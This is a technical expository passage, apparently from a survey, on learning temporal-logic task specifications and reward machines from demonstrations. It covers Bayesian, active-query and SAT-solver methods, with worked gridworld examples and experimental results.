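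The method scores each automaton by its encoded length plus the surprise of the demonstrations under it, and prefers lower totals. An extra node is worthwhile only if it makes the demonstrated behaviour sufficiently more probable. This determines how little memory is enough, though the result depends on how heavily the observer weighs simplicity.

Given prior knowledge of recharging and lava, the method used one unfinished demonstration to find, in fewer than six rounds, a probable automaton that included the drying rule. In a second experiment, given two complete demonstrations and no prior knowledge of the task, it again learned that the robot must dry off and also learned to treat lava as a permanent failure.

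The method could learn from so few demonstrations partly because Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues simplified the records. They deleted the blank tiles and merged repeats of the same colour, so the method could not have learned a rule such as "stay on brown for two steps". The learned automata also differed from the true one in what they required after certain events, because the differences hardly affected behaviour on this grid, so more demonstrations on the same grid would not help much. For example, nobody can learn that a robot avoids lava by watching it on a grid without lava.

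### Learning from successes and failures

An observer who has examples of failure can rule out many candidate rules without modelling the demonstrator. In *LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Afzal, Gambhir and colleagues (2021) start with one set of runs labelled good and another labelled bad, then look for an LTL formula that every good run satisfies and every bad run violates.

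In their example, a robot must collect some cargo and, after that, avoid danger and reach a meeting point. A run that passes through danger, then the cargo, then the meeting point is good. If the robot passes through danger again after collecting the cargo, the run is bad. Both runs satisfy "eventually reach the meeting point", so this rule is not enough to distinguish them.

Many formulas usually fit both sets, so Afzal and colleagues score them for simplicity. Their formulas use only "always", "eventually" and the ordinary logical connectives. One parameter lowers the score for each level of nesting, and another gives less weight to events late in a run. Unnecessary parts also lower the score. If a robot stays on grass throughout, "always on grass" and "always on grass or road" both fit, but with the parameter values from their experiments the second formula scores 60% lower.

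In a short conference paper with the same title, Afzal, Gambhir and colleagues (2023) tested the method on random ten-by-ten grids. They generated 1,000 good and 1,000 bad runs for each formula. They measured error by comparing the best policies for the learned and true formulas, judging both policies by the true formula. The average error was 0.031 for their thorough search and 0.037 for a faster one, against 0.112 for an existing tool. The thorough search and the existing tool were too slow for the full data, so they used a small random sample.

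The good runs in this test came from random moves that happened to fit the formula, not from an expert pursuing a goal. This suits the method because it uses no model of the environment or of how the demonstrator chooses. Without a model of the environment, however, the method can wrongly treat a fact about the world as part of the task. If a wall keeps every good run out of one corner and some bad runs come from a grid without the wall, "never enter that corner" might look like a requirement. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' score would give this rule no credit in the grid with the wall, since random moves would satisfy it too.

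The labels also have to be right. If someone labels a failed attempt as good, the true formula won't fit the data and the search will exclude it. An ordinary record of behaviour contains no bad runs, because it shows what a person did, not what they would have counted as failure. *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* describes a method that needs only good examples and that learned a multi-stage task on a real robot arm.

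### Asking which sequences succeed

The observer can also ask for the missing labels. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses L*, a standard algorithm for learning an automaton through queries. Each query is a sequence of subgoals, such as "buildings, then trees". A teacher tries the sequence and reports whether it completed the task. If it did, the teacher also gives several demonstrations.

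The algorithm constructs an automaton from the answers. It then forms the product MDP and trains a neural network on the demonstrations to produce a reward for each product state. If the resulting policy fails too often, the algorithm finds a sequence that the automaton classifies wrongly and asks more questions.

In the hardest test, a flying robot had to visit areas of buildings, trees, barrels and stones in that order and then return to an area of buildings. Any other order counted as failure. One intermediate automaton accepted the correct sequence but also allowed the robot to recover after a wrong turn. Demonstrations without wrong turns provide no evidence against that automaton, but the answer to a question can. The algorithm found the correct automaton within three rounds.

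Memarian and colleagues then tried the learned rewards in ten new environments. With the full method, the robot completed the hardest task in 96% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for a version without memory. A third version had four bits of memory, each recording whether the robot had visited one type of area. It did nearly as well as the full method on an easier task but succeeded in only 11% of attempts on the hardest one. That task requires the robot to return to the buildings, and the four bits can't distinguish its first visit from its last.

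An observer can also ask questions to settle ambiguities that behaviour leaves open. For example, someone watching the agent in the corridor could ask whether a morning with two coffees would count as a success. In Memarian and colleagues' experiments, however, the environment signals success, so the reward for completing the task is not hidden. Learning what a person values this way would mean relying on that person's judgement of many unfamiliar sequences.

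### Where the events come from

A readable rule has practical advantages over a table of numbers. An engineer can read the drying rule, correct it and apply it to a new grid. With numerical rewards, as Afzal and colleagues point out, it is hard to say what distinguishes an action with a reward of 4.999 from one with 5.001.

However, in all of these experiments the researchers chose the events that the rules refer to, such as colours, danger or types of area. If the robot's sensor could not recognise brown tiles, the drying rule would be impossible to express, and the simpler "never recharge after touching water" would conflict with every demonstration in which the robot got wet, dried off and recharged. Some other rule would score highest and be just as easy to read. A good check is to look for behaviour that remains surprising under the winning rule. If the robot keeps making detours to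 the same few tiles for no apparent reason, the list of events is probably missing something.

The events also determine which situations the rule treats as equivalent. A rule about "yellow" applies to every yellow tile, even if the demonstrator always chose the one nearest the door. But if the drying rule predicts the robot's behaviour much better than any rule that ignores drying, the robot's choices do depend on whether it has dried off since it was last in the water. The choices don't show whether the robot represents this as being wet, as an unfinished errand or in some other way. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) infers a reward machine from the states themselves instead of from events.

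## Bayesian inference of reward machines from demonstrations

Unlike a yes-or-no rule, a reward machine can describe someone who prefers strong coffee but will settle for weak, because it can give a reward of 2 for bringing strong coffee to the office and 1 for weak. Topper, Velasquez and Atia, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer such machines from demonstrations, without seeing any rewards. They keep Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian approach, but their candidates are reward machines instead of lists of one reward per state.

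### Scoring a candidate machine

Ordinary Bayesian IRL stores a demonstration as pairs of states and actions. Topper and colleagues also store the sequence of labels that the expert encountered before each choice. In the corridor, the first choice in the middle cell is stored as "middle, nothing yet, left", and the second as "middle, coffee, right".

To score a candidate machine R, the algorithm feeds it each stored label sequence and notes the node u it ends in. It then solves the product MDP to find the value Q* of every action in every pair of state and node. The expert is assumed to be Boltzmann-rational, so the probability of the N recorded choices is

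$$P(D\mid R)\ \propto\ \prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,u_i,a_i)}}{\sum_{a}e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,u_i,a)}}.$$

The demonstrations are the same for every candidate reward machine, but each machine maps histories to nodes differently. If a machine maps two histories to the same node, it must predict the same behaviour after both.

In the corridor example, with γ = 0.9 and β = 10, one candidate reward machine gives a reward of 1 for reaching the office after coffee. It assigns the observed morning a probability of 0.87. A second candidate gives the same reward for reaching the office with or without coffee. It assigns a probability of only 0.13 to the first step left and 0.11 to the whole morning. After ten such mornings, the first machine's likelihood is about 700 million times the second's.

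### Why the answer is a single machine

Ramachandran and Amir sampled many rewards from the posterior distribution and averaged them. Topper and colleagues write that it isn't clear what averaging reward machines would mean. Node 2 might stand for "has coffee" in one sample and "has stepped on a decoration" in another. If one machine moves to node 2 on a label and another moves to node 3, there is no node halfway between them. Topper and colleagues therefore look for the single most probable machine.

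There is an argument for this choice even with ordinary rewards. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that Choi and Kim objected to the average because it includes rewards that fit the expert's behaviour badly, so the best policy for the average may differ from what the expert did. Ramachandran and Amir favoured the average, arguing that it minimises the expected loss from choosing the wrong policy.

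An observer could run several reward machines on the same history and average the rewards they give. But planning with that average would require tracking every machine's node at once, and ten machines with three nodes each can have up to 59,049 combinations of nodes.

Reporting only one machine also hides how uncertain the inference is. Topper and colleagues suggest that a later version could ask the expert what it would do in the situations where the learner is least certain. To find those situations, the learner would need to keep several plausible machines.

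### Searching through the machines

A candidate machine consists of two tables, one giving the next node and the other giving the reward for every combination of node and label. With three nodes, three labels and two possible rewards, there are already about 10 million ways to fill in the tables.

The search uses simulated annealing. It starts from a random machine and repeatedly proposes a changed version. It always accepts a better machine and sometimes accepts a worse one, which helps it escape from machines that no small change can improve. How readily it accepts worse machines depends on a temperature parameter, which falls as the search goes on.

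Topper and colleagues first tried changing one entry at a time, but the search got stuck because adding a stage to a task usually takes several changes that only work together. Suppose the current machine for the corridor rewards the office in its first node. Sending "coffee" to a second node with no rewards would make the trip to the coffee machine look like a mistake. The change helps only if the office also gives a reward in the second node and stops giving one in the first. The final method therefore changes each entry independently, with a probability that starts at one half and falls until a proposal changes only one or two entries on average.

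The prior favours machines in which most events don't matter. Each entry gives zero reward with probability 3/4 and leaves the machine in the same node with probability 3/5, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the alternatives. With three nodes and two possible rewards, each non-zero reward and each change of node divides a machine's prior probability by three. A uniform prior was less useful in early experiments.

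The search accepts a proposed machine R′ in place of R with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{P(D\mid R')}{P(D\mid R)}\right)^{1/T}\frac{P(R')}{P(R)}\right),$$

where T is the temperature. Standard annealing would raise the prior ratio to the power 1/T as well.

Topper and colleagues set β to 50 because with a low β the true machine would predict more mistakes than the expert makes, and a wrong machine could then look more plausible. At β = 50, a hundred mornings of coffee in the corridor make the correct machine more than 10⁴¹² times as likely as the one that always rewards the office. A search that used this ratio directly would almost never accept a worse machine. At a temperature of 100,000, where the search for the coffee task begins, the ratio shrinks to 1.01, and at the final temperature of 300 it is about 24. Applying the final temperature to the prior as well would shrink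 a threefold preference for the simpler machine to 1.004, leaving it almost no influence.

The algorithm also uses the final temperature to select one machine from all those it has tried. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/300 amounts to counting each recorded choice as 1/300 of a choice. The coffee demonstrations contain up to 10,000 choices, which therefore carry about as much weight as 33 would without tempering. The selected machine is the most probable only under this reduced weighting, and a different final temperature could lead the algorithm to select a different machine.

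### Three gridworlds

The first test is the recharging task from the previous section. In the second, the agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations, and each move has a 10% chance of slipping sideways. The third removes the slipping and uses two different coffee machines. One makes strong coffee, which earns a reward of 2 at the office, and the other makes weak coffee, which earns 1. Topper and colleagues ran each search three times and kept the reward machine with the highest score. They then trained a learner on that reward machine and measured the true reward the learner earned over 100 runs.

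| | Recharge | Coffee | Two kinds of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the machine | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Demonstrations | 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Steps per demonstration | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Proposals per search | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expert's average reward | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Learner's average reward | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |

The learner can do better than the expert because the expert is designed to make mistakes. In the corridor, a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 10 turns the wrong way 13% of the time when carrying coffee. A learner that copied the expert's actions would copy these mistakes. The Bayesian method instead treats them as noise, provided they don't consistently fit some other reward. The learner then acts optimally for the reward it has inferred. An expert who always made the same mistake would be harder to improve on, because the method could interpret the mistake as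 a preference.

The gain in the third task is clear, since 2.0 is the highest possible score, but the gain in the second is less certain. Each run of the second task earns either 0 or 1, so an average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.05. If the expert's average also comes from 100 runs, the difference of 0.13 is slightly less than twice its standard error.

### A perfect score with the wrong machine

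Topper and colleagues also inspected the inferred reward machines. The one for the coffee task was exactly right, but the one for the recharging task was not, although its learner scored as well as the expert. It correctly rewarded reaching the recharge station and gave nothing for touching lava, but it omitted the rule that recharging while wet earns nothing. The best route in that grid doesn't go through water, so the omission didn't affect the score. If water lay across the direct route, the learner could walk through it, recharge while wet and earn nothing.

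Topper and colleagues explain that the demonstrations contained little evidence about recharging while wet because the expert rarely did it. The prior and the tempering probably made this problem worse. A machine that remembers being wet needs one transition for the water and another for the towel, and each transition divides the machine's prior probability by three. Tempering reduces the weight of the few choices that would support adding these transitions.

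With two kinds of coffee, the inferred machine had one wrong transition. If the agent steps on a decoration while carrying strong coffee, the true machine ends the task with no reward, but the inferred one continues as if the coffee were weak. In this grid, an optimal agent avoids the decorations under either machine. The error could matter in a building where avoiding them takes a detour of seven or more steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner would walk over a decoration, expecting a reward of 1, rather than take the detour for a reward of 2, and it would get nothing.

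These errors could come from the evidence, if the true machine scores lower than the selected one, or from the search, if the true machine scores higher but the search never proposed it. Scoring the true machine in the same way would show which.

In some cases even unlimited data would not help. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, study environments in which the next observation depends on history. They prove that if two candidate models give the same probability to everything that can happen under the agent's policy, the posterior odds between them always equal the prior odds. In their example, an agent reaches every memory state but never takes the one action whose outcome depends on the memory. By the same reasoning, if two reward machines predict the same choices after every history the expert can encounter, only the prior can favour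 one of them.

Murjani and Patel point out that Topper and colleagues offer no guarantee about which reward machines can be identified from behaviour. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) provides such a guarantee for an observer who knows enough of the expert's policy. For the recharging task, it would be useful to put the expert in water near the recharge station and see whether it looks for a towel first.

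### What the observer was told

The observer knows the correct number of nodes, and so already knows how much memory the task needs. Topper and colleagues would prefer to infer the number of nodes too, and suggest a sampling method that can move between machines of different sizes.

The observer also knows the possible reward values, so in the third task it only had to work out which reward went with which coffee. Recovering the correct rewards of 2 and 1 is therefore less impressive than if the method had found the numbers itself. Knowing the values also removes much of the ambiguity that potential shaping causes, because most potentials would produce rewards that aren't on the list.

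Finally, the observer knows the labels, just as in the experiments on yes-or-no rules.

Topper and colleagues say that their method compares favourably with the rule-inference method of Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, but they did not run the older method because they judged it too slow. It has to work out which rules imply which others, and with millions of candidate machines this would mean checking trillions of pairs, which would take weeks or months. The later automaton search by Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues avoids this step and would have been a more suitable comparison.

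The new method also requires a lot of computation, because it solves a product MDP for every proposal. Running three searches of 10,000 proposals each means solving about 30,000 product MDPs for one small grid. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still lists repeated planning as one of the main difficulties of Bayesian IRL. Topper and colleagues suggest estimating values only for the states and actions in the demonstrations.

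### When a person draws the machine

An engineer who knows the stages of a task may need help only with the numerical values. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, Zhou and Li (2022) let a person specify the machine's nodes and transitions and leave "holes" for the unknown values. Most holes are rewards, but some appear in the conditions for a transition. A symbolic reward machine can also count events over the whole history, so its memory need not be finite.

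One of their tasks shows why counting helps. An agent has to search several rooms for a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up an object. Rewarding each opened door encourages the agent to search, but also to open and close doors indefinitely. The symbolic machine therefore limits the total reward for opening doors before the agent finds the key. If the key is worth 1, opening a door 0.1 and closing one −0.1, only the first four openings earn a reward. The machine then subtracts the door rewards from the reward for the key, so the agent in effect receives part of the key's reward early.

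The person can also restrict the values, for example by requiring that picking up the key and dropping it unused not give a positive total. Otherwise, the agent could accumulate reward by repeating the two actions.

Zhou and Li fill the holes by training three components together. One neural network learns a reward that distinguishes the expert's steps from the agent's. A second network maintains a Gaussian distribution over the holes' values and adjusts it to bring the machine's rewards close to the first network's. The agent then trains on the machine with the most likely values, and the cycle repeats. The neural reward is necessary because a slight change in a value can make the machine's output jump, which rules out ordinary gradient methods. Since the person has fixed the structure, a hole has the same meaning in every sample, and the most likely values are the Gaussian's means.

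With ten demonstrations, the method learned all three test tasks, while two standard IRL methods scored close to zero on each. Using only one demonstration made little difference. Reward machines with values learned in small grids also helped new agents learn faster in larger grids.

Much of this success came from the structure and restrictions that the person supplied. Without restrictions on the values, the method still learned the easiest task but failed on the other two. Restricting only the signs of the values restored performance. But the structure and restrictions were not enough on their own. When Zhou and Li filled the holes with random values that satisfied the restrictions, agents in a larger version of the key search learned nothing.

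Performance also depended on the reward machine's structure. Zhou and Li designed three machines for the hardest task, and the one that worked best in a two-room maze did worst in a nine-room maze. They suspect it gave rewards too rarely in the larger maze.

None of these tests shows that the demonstrator valued opening doors or dropping keys. The inferred rewards help an agent learn the task, but a demonstrator who cared only about the final object could have produced the same demonstrations. To learn what the demonstrator valued, an observer would have to compare different reward structures, including one that rewards only the final object.

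## Recovering a reward machine and its events from a policy

Topper and colleagues' Bayesian search returns one reward machine and doesn't show how many others fit equally well. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) work out which reward machines can be told apart by observing an agent's behaviour, and their algorithm can list every machine that fits.

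Their observer knows the environment, the label of every state and an upper limit on the number of nodes, but sees neither the rewards nor the current node. In the first part of the paper, the observer also knows the probability of each action in every state after every sequence of labels, up to some length, that can lead there. Shehab and colleagues call this the prefix tree policy. No record of an agent's actions fully contains these probabilities. An observer could look them up for a computer program, but has to estimate them for a person or an animal.

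### Different actions mean different nodes

The agent in this model maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\Big[r_t+\lambda\,H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,u_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here u_t is the node of the reward machine at time t, H is the entropy of the agent's choice, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Such an agent chooses actions with Boltzmann probabilities, where β = 1/λ. Its best policy is unique and depends only on the current state and node.

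If two histories lead to the same node, the agent must therefore behave identically after both whenever it is in the same state. So if it behaves differently, the histories must lead to different nodes. Write σ and σ′ for two sequences of labels, and δ*(σ) for the node that σ leads to. Then

$$\pi(a\mid s,\sigma)\neq\pi(a\mid s,\sigma')\quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta^*(\sigma)\neq\delta^*(\sigma').$$

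In the corridor, the agent's first choice in the middle cell comes after the label "blank", and its second comes after "blank, coffee, blank". With β = 10, the agent almost always goes left the first time, but only 13% of the time after that. The observer can therefore conclude that the two histories must lead to different nodes, without knowing anything about what the agent wants.

The lemma depends on the policy being unique. An agent that took any one of the best actions could break ties one way on its first visit to a state and another way on its second. An observer using the lemma would then mistake this arbitrary choice for memory in the reward. This can't happen with a maximum-entropy agent, because it chooses equally good actions with equal probability. It also takes every action sometimes, so every possible history will turn up in a long enough record.

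The lemma assumes that any memory belongs to the reward, not to the agent's knowledge of the world. Its converse does not hold, because an agent may behave identically in two different nodes.

### Turning pairs of histories into a machine

Each pair of histories with different behaviour becomes a constraint on the machine's transitions. Shehab and colleagues pass these constraints to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy every constraint. Each possible transition, such as "coffee moves the machine from node 1 to node 2", has its own variable, so a machine with four nodes and four labels needs 64 variables.

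For each label k, the variables form a matrix B_k, with a 1 in row i and column j if k moves the machine from node i to node j. Let e₁ be the vector that has a 1 for the starting node and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying e₁ by the transposed matrix of each label in turn moves the 1 to the node that the history leads to. The constraint is that two histories k₁…k_l and k′₁…k′_m never put the 1 in the same place:

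$$(B_{k_l}^{\top}\cdots B_{k_1}^{\top}e_1)\wedge(B_{k'_m}^{\top}\cdots B_{k'_1}^{\top}e_1)=0.$$

Further constraints ensure that each label leads from each node to exactly one node. The algorithm starts with one node and adds more until the solver finds a solution. To list the other solutions of that size, the observer forbids the solution just found and runs the solver again.

The corridor is small enough to solve by hand. A single node fails because both histories would lead to it. With two nodes, there are 16 ways to fill in the transitions for "blank" and "coffee". The office's transitions don't matter because the office ends the run. Four of the 16 ways send "blank" and "blank, coffee, blank" to different nodes.

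In two of those four, a second coffee returns the machine to the node it was in before the first coffee. The observer can rule these out by checking what the agent does after a second coffee, which it fetches only 13% of the time. That leaves the correct machine and one that switches nodes at every blank cell. These two group the agent's histories in the same way in this corridor, because the agent never enters two blank cells in a row. The observer could possibly tell them apart in a longer corridor.

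Shehab and colleagues usually add another assumption, called non-stuttering, which means that if a label moves the machine into a node, repeating that label leaves it there. Of the four machines, only the correct one meets this condition, so the observer no longer needs to see a second coffee. The assumption suits tasks in which it doesn't matter how long the agent stays somewhere, but it would be wrong for a task such as "wait at the coffee machine for two steps".

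### Fitting the rewards

Once the observer knows the transitions, it can build the product MDP and work out the agent's policy on it. What remains is ordinary IRL, with the restriction that the reward depends only on the node and the next label. Let V(s, u) be the agent's value in state s and node u, including the entropy bonus, and let u′ be the next node. For a maximum-entropy agent,

$$\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s,u)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\big[r(u,L(s'))+\gamma V(s',u')\big]-V(s,u),$$

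where L(s′) is the label of the next state. These equations are linear in the unknown rewards and values. With four actions, each pair of state and node contributes four equations and only one unknown value. There is also one unknown reward for each combination of node and label.

The restriction on the reward removes much of the usual ambiguity, but a potential that depends only on the node can still change the rewards without changing behaviour. Suppose a robot patrols four rooms in order and gets a reward of 1 for completing each round. With γ = 0.9, adding a potential of 0.5 to the node that means "room A done, room B next" gives the robot 0.45 for reaching room A, −0.05 for each later step before it reaches room B, and −0.5 for reaching room B. The robot behaves as before, so the fitted rewards don't show that it prefers room A.

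### How long the histories have to be

The observer can only examine histories of limited length, and the agent might behave in a new way after a longer one. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of up to

$$|S|\,u_{\max}^2$$

labels are enough, where |S| is the number of states in the environment and u_max is the limit on the number of nodes. Constraints from longer histories never rule out another machine.

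The proof runs the true machine and the inferred one side by side on the same history. Each step of the run has a state, a node of the true machine and a node of the inferred machine, so there are at most |S|·u_max² possible combinations. Now suppose that the inferred machine sends some long pair of histories to the same node, even though the agent behaves differently after them.

Suppose the inferred machine sends two histories to the same node even though the agent behaves differently after them. A history longer than the bound must repeat some combination of state, node in the true machine and node in the inferred machine. The observer can cut out everything between the two occurrences, because the agent could have continued from the first exactly as it did from the second. The shortened history ends in the same state and in the same node of each machine. Repeating this brings both histories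 within the bound, where the agent still behaves differently after them and the inferred machine still sends them to the same node. But the solver already had a constraint against merging that short pair, so the inferred machine could not have satisfied it.

The patrol robot's world is a four-by-four grid with four cells in each room, and its reward machine has four nodes, so the guarantee requires histories of 256 labels. In practice, histories of six labels were enough. With these, the solver found six machines that differ only in how the three nodes other than the starting one are numbered. The non-stuttering assumption reduced the number of constraint pairs from 168,341 to 7,264, and the solver then took less than a second.

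An observer can justify stopping early in such a case. The true machine satisfies every correct constraint, so if all the solutions are equivalent to each other, they are equivalent to the true machine. This holds only if the observer lists the solutions with the maximum number of nodes. If the observer stops at the smallest machine that fits short histories, a longer history might still show that the task has another stage.

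The layout of the environment also affects how much history the observer needs. In a three-by-three version of the patrol with a hallway between the rooms, the robot has to pass through the hallway twice to get from A through B to C. The shortest history that reaches the last node therefore has five labels instead of three. Shehab and colleagues used histories of nine labels and again recovered the machine up to the names of its nodes. The theoretical bound is lower for this version, at 144, because the grid has fewer cells, even though the observer needs a longer history to reach the last node.

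### Machines that behaviour cannot separate

Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if the best policies for them assign the same action probabilities after every possible history. Machines are equivalent if they differ only in the names of their nodes or only by a potential on the nodes. Machines that give identical rewards for every sequence of labels are also equivalent, but equivalent machines don't always give identical rewards. For example, in a grid without water, a machine with the drying rule is equivalent to one without it.

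A block-stacking task shows how much this definition allows. A robot has three coloured blocks and three piles, which gives 60 arrangements. On each move, it transfers the top block from one pile to another. In the basic version, it gets a reward for building three arrangements, a, b and c, in that order. From histories of nine labels, the solver found the correct three-node machine and one renamed copy of it.

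In the harder version, the robot has to build a and then b without building a forbidden arrangement, d. If it succeeds, it gets a reward of 1 at every step forever. If it builds d, it gets 0.2 immediately and nothing afterward. After either outcome, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves blocks at random. An observer can't tell from these moves whether the robot succeeded or built d.

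Given up to four nodes and histories of eight labels, the solver found more than 1,000 machines that fit. With three nodes, it found only one, not counting renamed copies. This smaller machine uses the same node for success and failure, but its rewards can still reproduce what the robot does before it succeeds or fails. With γ = 0.9, for example, a single reward of 10 for building b is worth as much to the robot as a reward of 1 at every step forever. The robot's earlier moves therefore show that it prefers b to d, even though its later moves look the same after either.

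Choosing the machine with the fewest nodes is convenient here, but it isn't evidence that the robot stores success and failure in one node. The robot might have two separate nodes, and observing its behavior can't reveal this if the difference between them never affects an action.

### Estimating the policy from recorded runs

When the policy is known only from a record of actions, not exact probabilities, two histories will almost always show slightly different action frequencies, even if they lead to the same node. Shehab and colleagues therefore count a pair as different only if the gap is too large to be explained by chance. Some pairs will still be wrongly counted as different, and a single such error could leave the solver without a solution. They therefore use a weighted MAX-SAT solver, which can break some constraints and looks for the machine that minimizes the total weight of those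 it breaks.

They tested this on simulated block-stacking runs of 20 steps. The table shows how many machines fit. Two is the best possible result in both tasks, because two of the three nodes can swap names.

| Recorded runs | Build a, b, c | Build a, b, avoid d |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

In the first task, 5,000 runs reduced the candidates to four: the correct machine, one wrong machine and a renamed copy of each. The wrong machine differs in a single transition. If the robot builds a again after building a and b, the wrong machine requires it to build b again too. Ruling out this machine took up to 200 times as much data, because the robot seldom goes back to a at that stage. The same problem arose in the corridor, where the observer had to wait for a second coffee.

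In the second task, the observer still had to determine whether building d ends the task. It could do so by comparing robots that build a again after building d with robots that build a again without having built d. But a robot that has built d moves at random and seldom gets back to a within 20 steps, so even a million runs were not enough to answer the question.

The agent's randomness probably increases the amount of data needed. With λ = 1, an agent choosing between a reward of 1 and nothing, with no later consequences, takes the reward only about 2.7 times as often as it turns it down. Distinguishing two policies this random takes many observations of each. A less random agent would show clearer differences in common situations but would enter rare ones even less often.

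The lemma also requires the agent to be in the same state after both histories, which hardly ever happens exactly in a continuous world. Shehab and colleagues also applied their method to a simulated robot arm that had to reach three poses. They divided its joint angles and speeds into bins, which produced about 17.4 million states, and chose the arm's action as if it were at the centre of its current bin. Without this step, the arm might act differently at opposite edges of a bin, and the observer could mistake that for memory. Someone studying an animal can't impose this rule on it, so bins that are too coarse could make a memoryless animal look as if it had a reward machine.

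The only real data came from the mice in the labyrinth that Ke and colleagues also studied. Shehab and colleagues used 200 trajectories of 22 steps each and allowed the reward machine at most two nodes, and exactly one machine fitted the data. They interpret it as describing a mouse that first tries to reach the water and then explores the maze or goes home, which agrees with earlier studies of these animals.

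This is encouraging, but the limit of two nodes ruled out any account with three stages from the start. The data were also sparse. The mice never took most actions in most states, so about 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero. A maximum-entropy agent never has a zero probability, since that would require an infinitely bad action. Shehab and colleagues therefore raised every probability below 0.05 to that value before fitting the rewards, so the fitted rewards partly reflect their choice of 0.05.

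### When the observer does not know the events

So far the observer has known which states count as "coffee" or "room A". *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, a 2026 paper by the same three researchers, drops this assumption. The observer knows the agent's action probabilities after each sequence of states, and has to infer both the reward machine and the labelling function.

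The constraints are the same as before, but the solver has a second set of variables, such as "cell 7 has label 2". Write 𝐋_{pk} for the variable that gives state k the label p. The effect of entering state k on the machine's node is then

$$M_k=(B_1\wedge \mathbf{L}_{1k})\vee(B_2\wedge \mathbf{L}_{2k})\vee\cdots$$

This expression is the transition matrix of the label the solver assigned to state k. The algorithm multiplies these matrices along a sequence of states to find the final node, as it did before with the label matrices. The bound on the length of the histories and its proof are also the same.

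An inferred label is therefore a group of states that all have the same effect on the machine's node. In the patrol task, the robot heads for room B after entering any of room A's four cells, so the observer can group those cells without knowing that they form a room. With histories of nine states, the algorithm recovered the correct rooms and the correct machine. It found 36 solutions, which differ only in how they name the nodes (six ways) and the labels (six ways, with the first cell's label fixed). It did equally well when the rooms were shaped like Tetris pieces.

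In the other task, a warehouse robot goes back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point and has to avoid a danger zone of four cells. The algorithm gave separate labels to the pickup point, the drop-off point and the danger zone, and one label to all the remaining cells. It found 12 solutions that differ only in names.

The names are missing because the robot's behaviour doesn't show whether the danger zone contains a hole or a wet floor. If two of its four cells had holes and the other two had wet floors, with the same consequences for the task, all four would still share a label. But if the robot had to return to the start after a hole and could carry on after a wet floor, its later actions would differ and the observer could tell the two kinds of cell apart.

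Another limit is that these constraints cover only memory. Suppose that each step into a puddle reduces the robot's reward by 0.1 but has no effect on the rest of the task. The puddle leaves the node unchanged, as an ordinary cell does, so the constraints don't require the solver to give it a separate label. The observer could detect the difference only later, when fitting the rewards.

Without labels, a clock can also explain the agent's behavior in the corridor. Every cell has the same label, and the machine moves from node 1 to node 2 to node 3 and stays there. The agent always arrives in the middle cell for the second time on its third reading of the label, so the clock separates its two choices as well as a memory of the coffee does. The clock needs three nodes and one label, while the memory of the coffee needs two nodes and two labels. The non-stuttering assumption rules out the clock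 because it prevents a repeated label from continuing to change the node, but the assumption is optional in this paper. An observer who isn't sure of it could make the agent wait in the middle cell and see whether it still goes to fetch coffee.

### Choosing which histories to examine

Examining every history quickly becomes impractical. The patrol task has about 382,000 sequences of up to nine states, which produce about 414 million pairs with different behaviour. Most of these pairs are redundant. In the exhaustive experiment, Shehab and colleagues gave the solver a random sample of 5,000 pairs for each final cell, and it still found the right answer.

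Their active method looks for useful pairs instead. It starts from short histories, which leave many candidate machines, and samples some of them. It then generates pairs of longer histories that end in the same cell. It scores each pair by how evenly the sampled candidates split between sending both histories to the same node and sending them to different nodes. The method checks the agent's action probabilities for the 250 highest-scoring pairs, adds a constraint for every pair whose probabilities differ, and repeats the process with histories one step longer.

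If the agent behaves differently after a pair on which the candidates split evenly, the new constraint eliminates about half of them. Identical behaviour adds no constraint, because two different nodes can produce the same behaviour. The questions are therefore less efficient than a binary search, in which every answer halves the possibilities.

In the patrol task, histories of six states left 1,152 candidates. With samples of 200 candidates, 96.6% of 30 trials reached the correct set of 36 solutions by the time the histories were 13 states long. With samples of 100, 83.3% did. Choosing the pairs at random left an average of 378 candidates.

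The difference was greater in the warehouse. The method started from histories of only three states, which left more than 150,000 candidates, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them. With samples of 100, all 15 trials reached the correct answer by a history length of 12. With samples of 50, the method needed histories of up to 18 states. Random pairs produced no useful constraints, even at a length of 20.

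The next table compares the costs for the patrol task.

| | All histories | Selected histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 states | 13 states |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Pairs with different behaviour | 414 million | 0.29 million |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

The active method reduces memory use much more than running time. It still took 3,545 seconds, which is a long time for a grid of 16 cells. Solving the initial problem with histories of six states took about 2,350 of those seconds, and finding good pairs took most of the rest.

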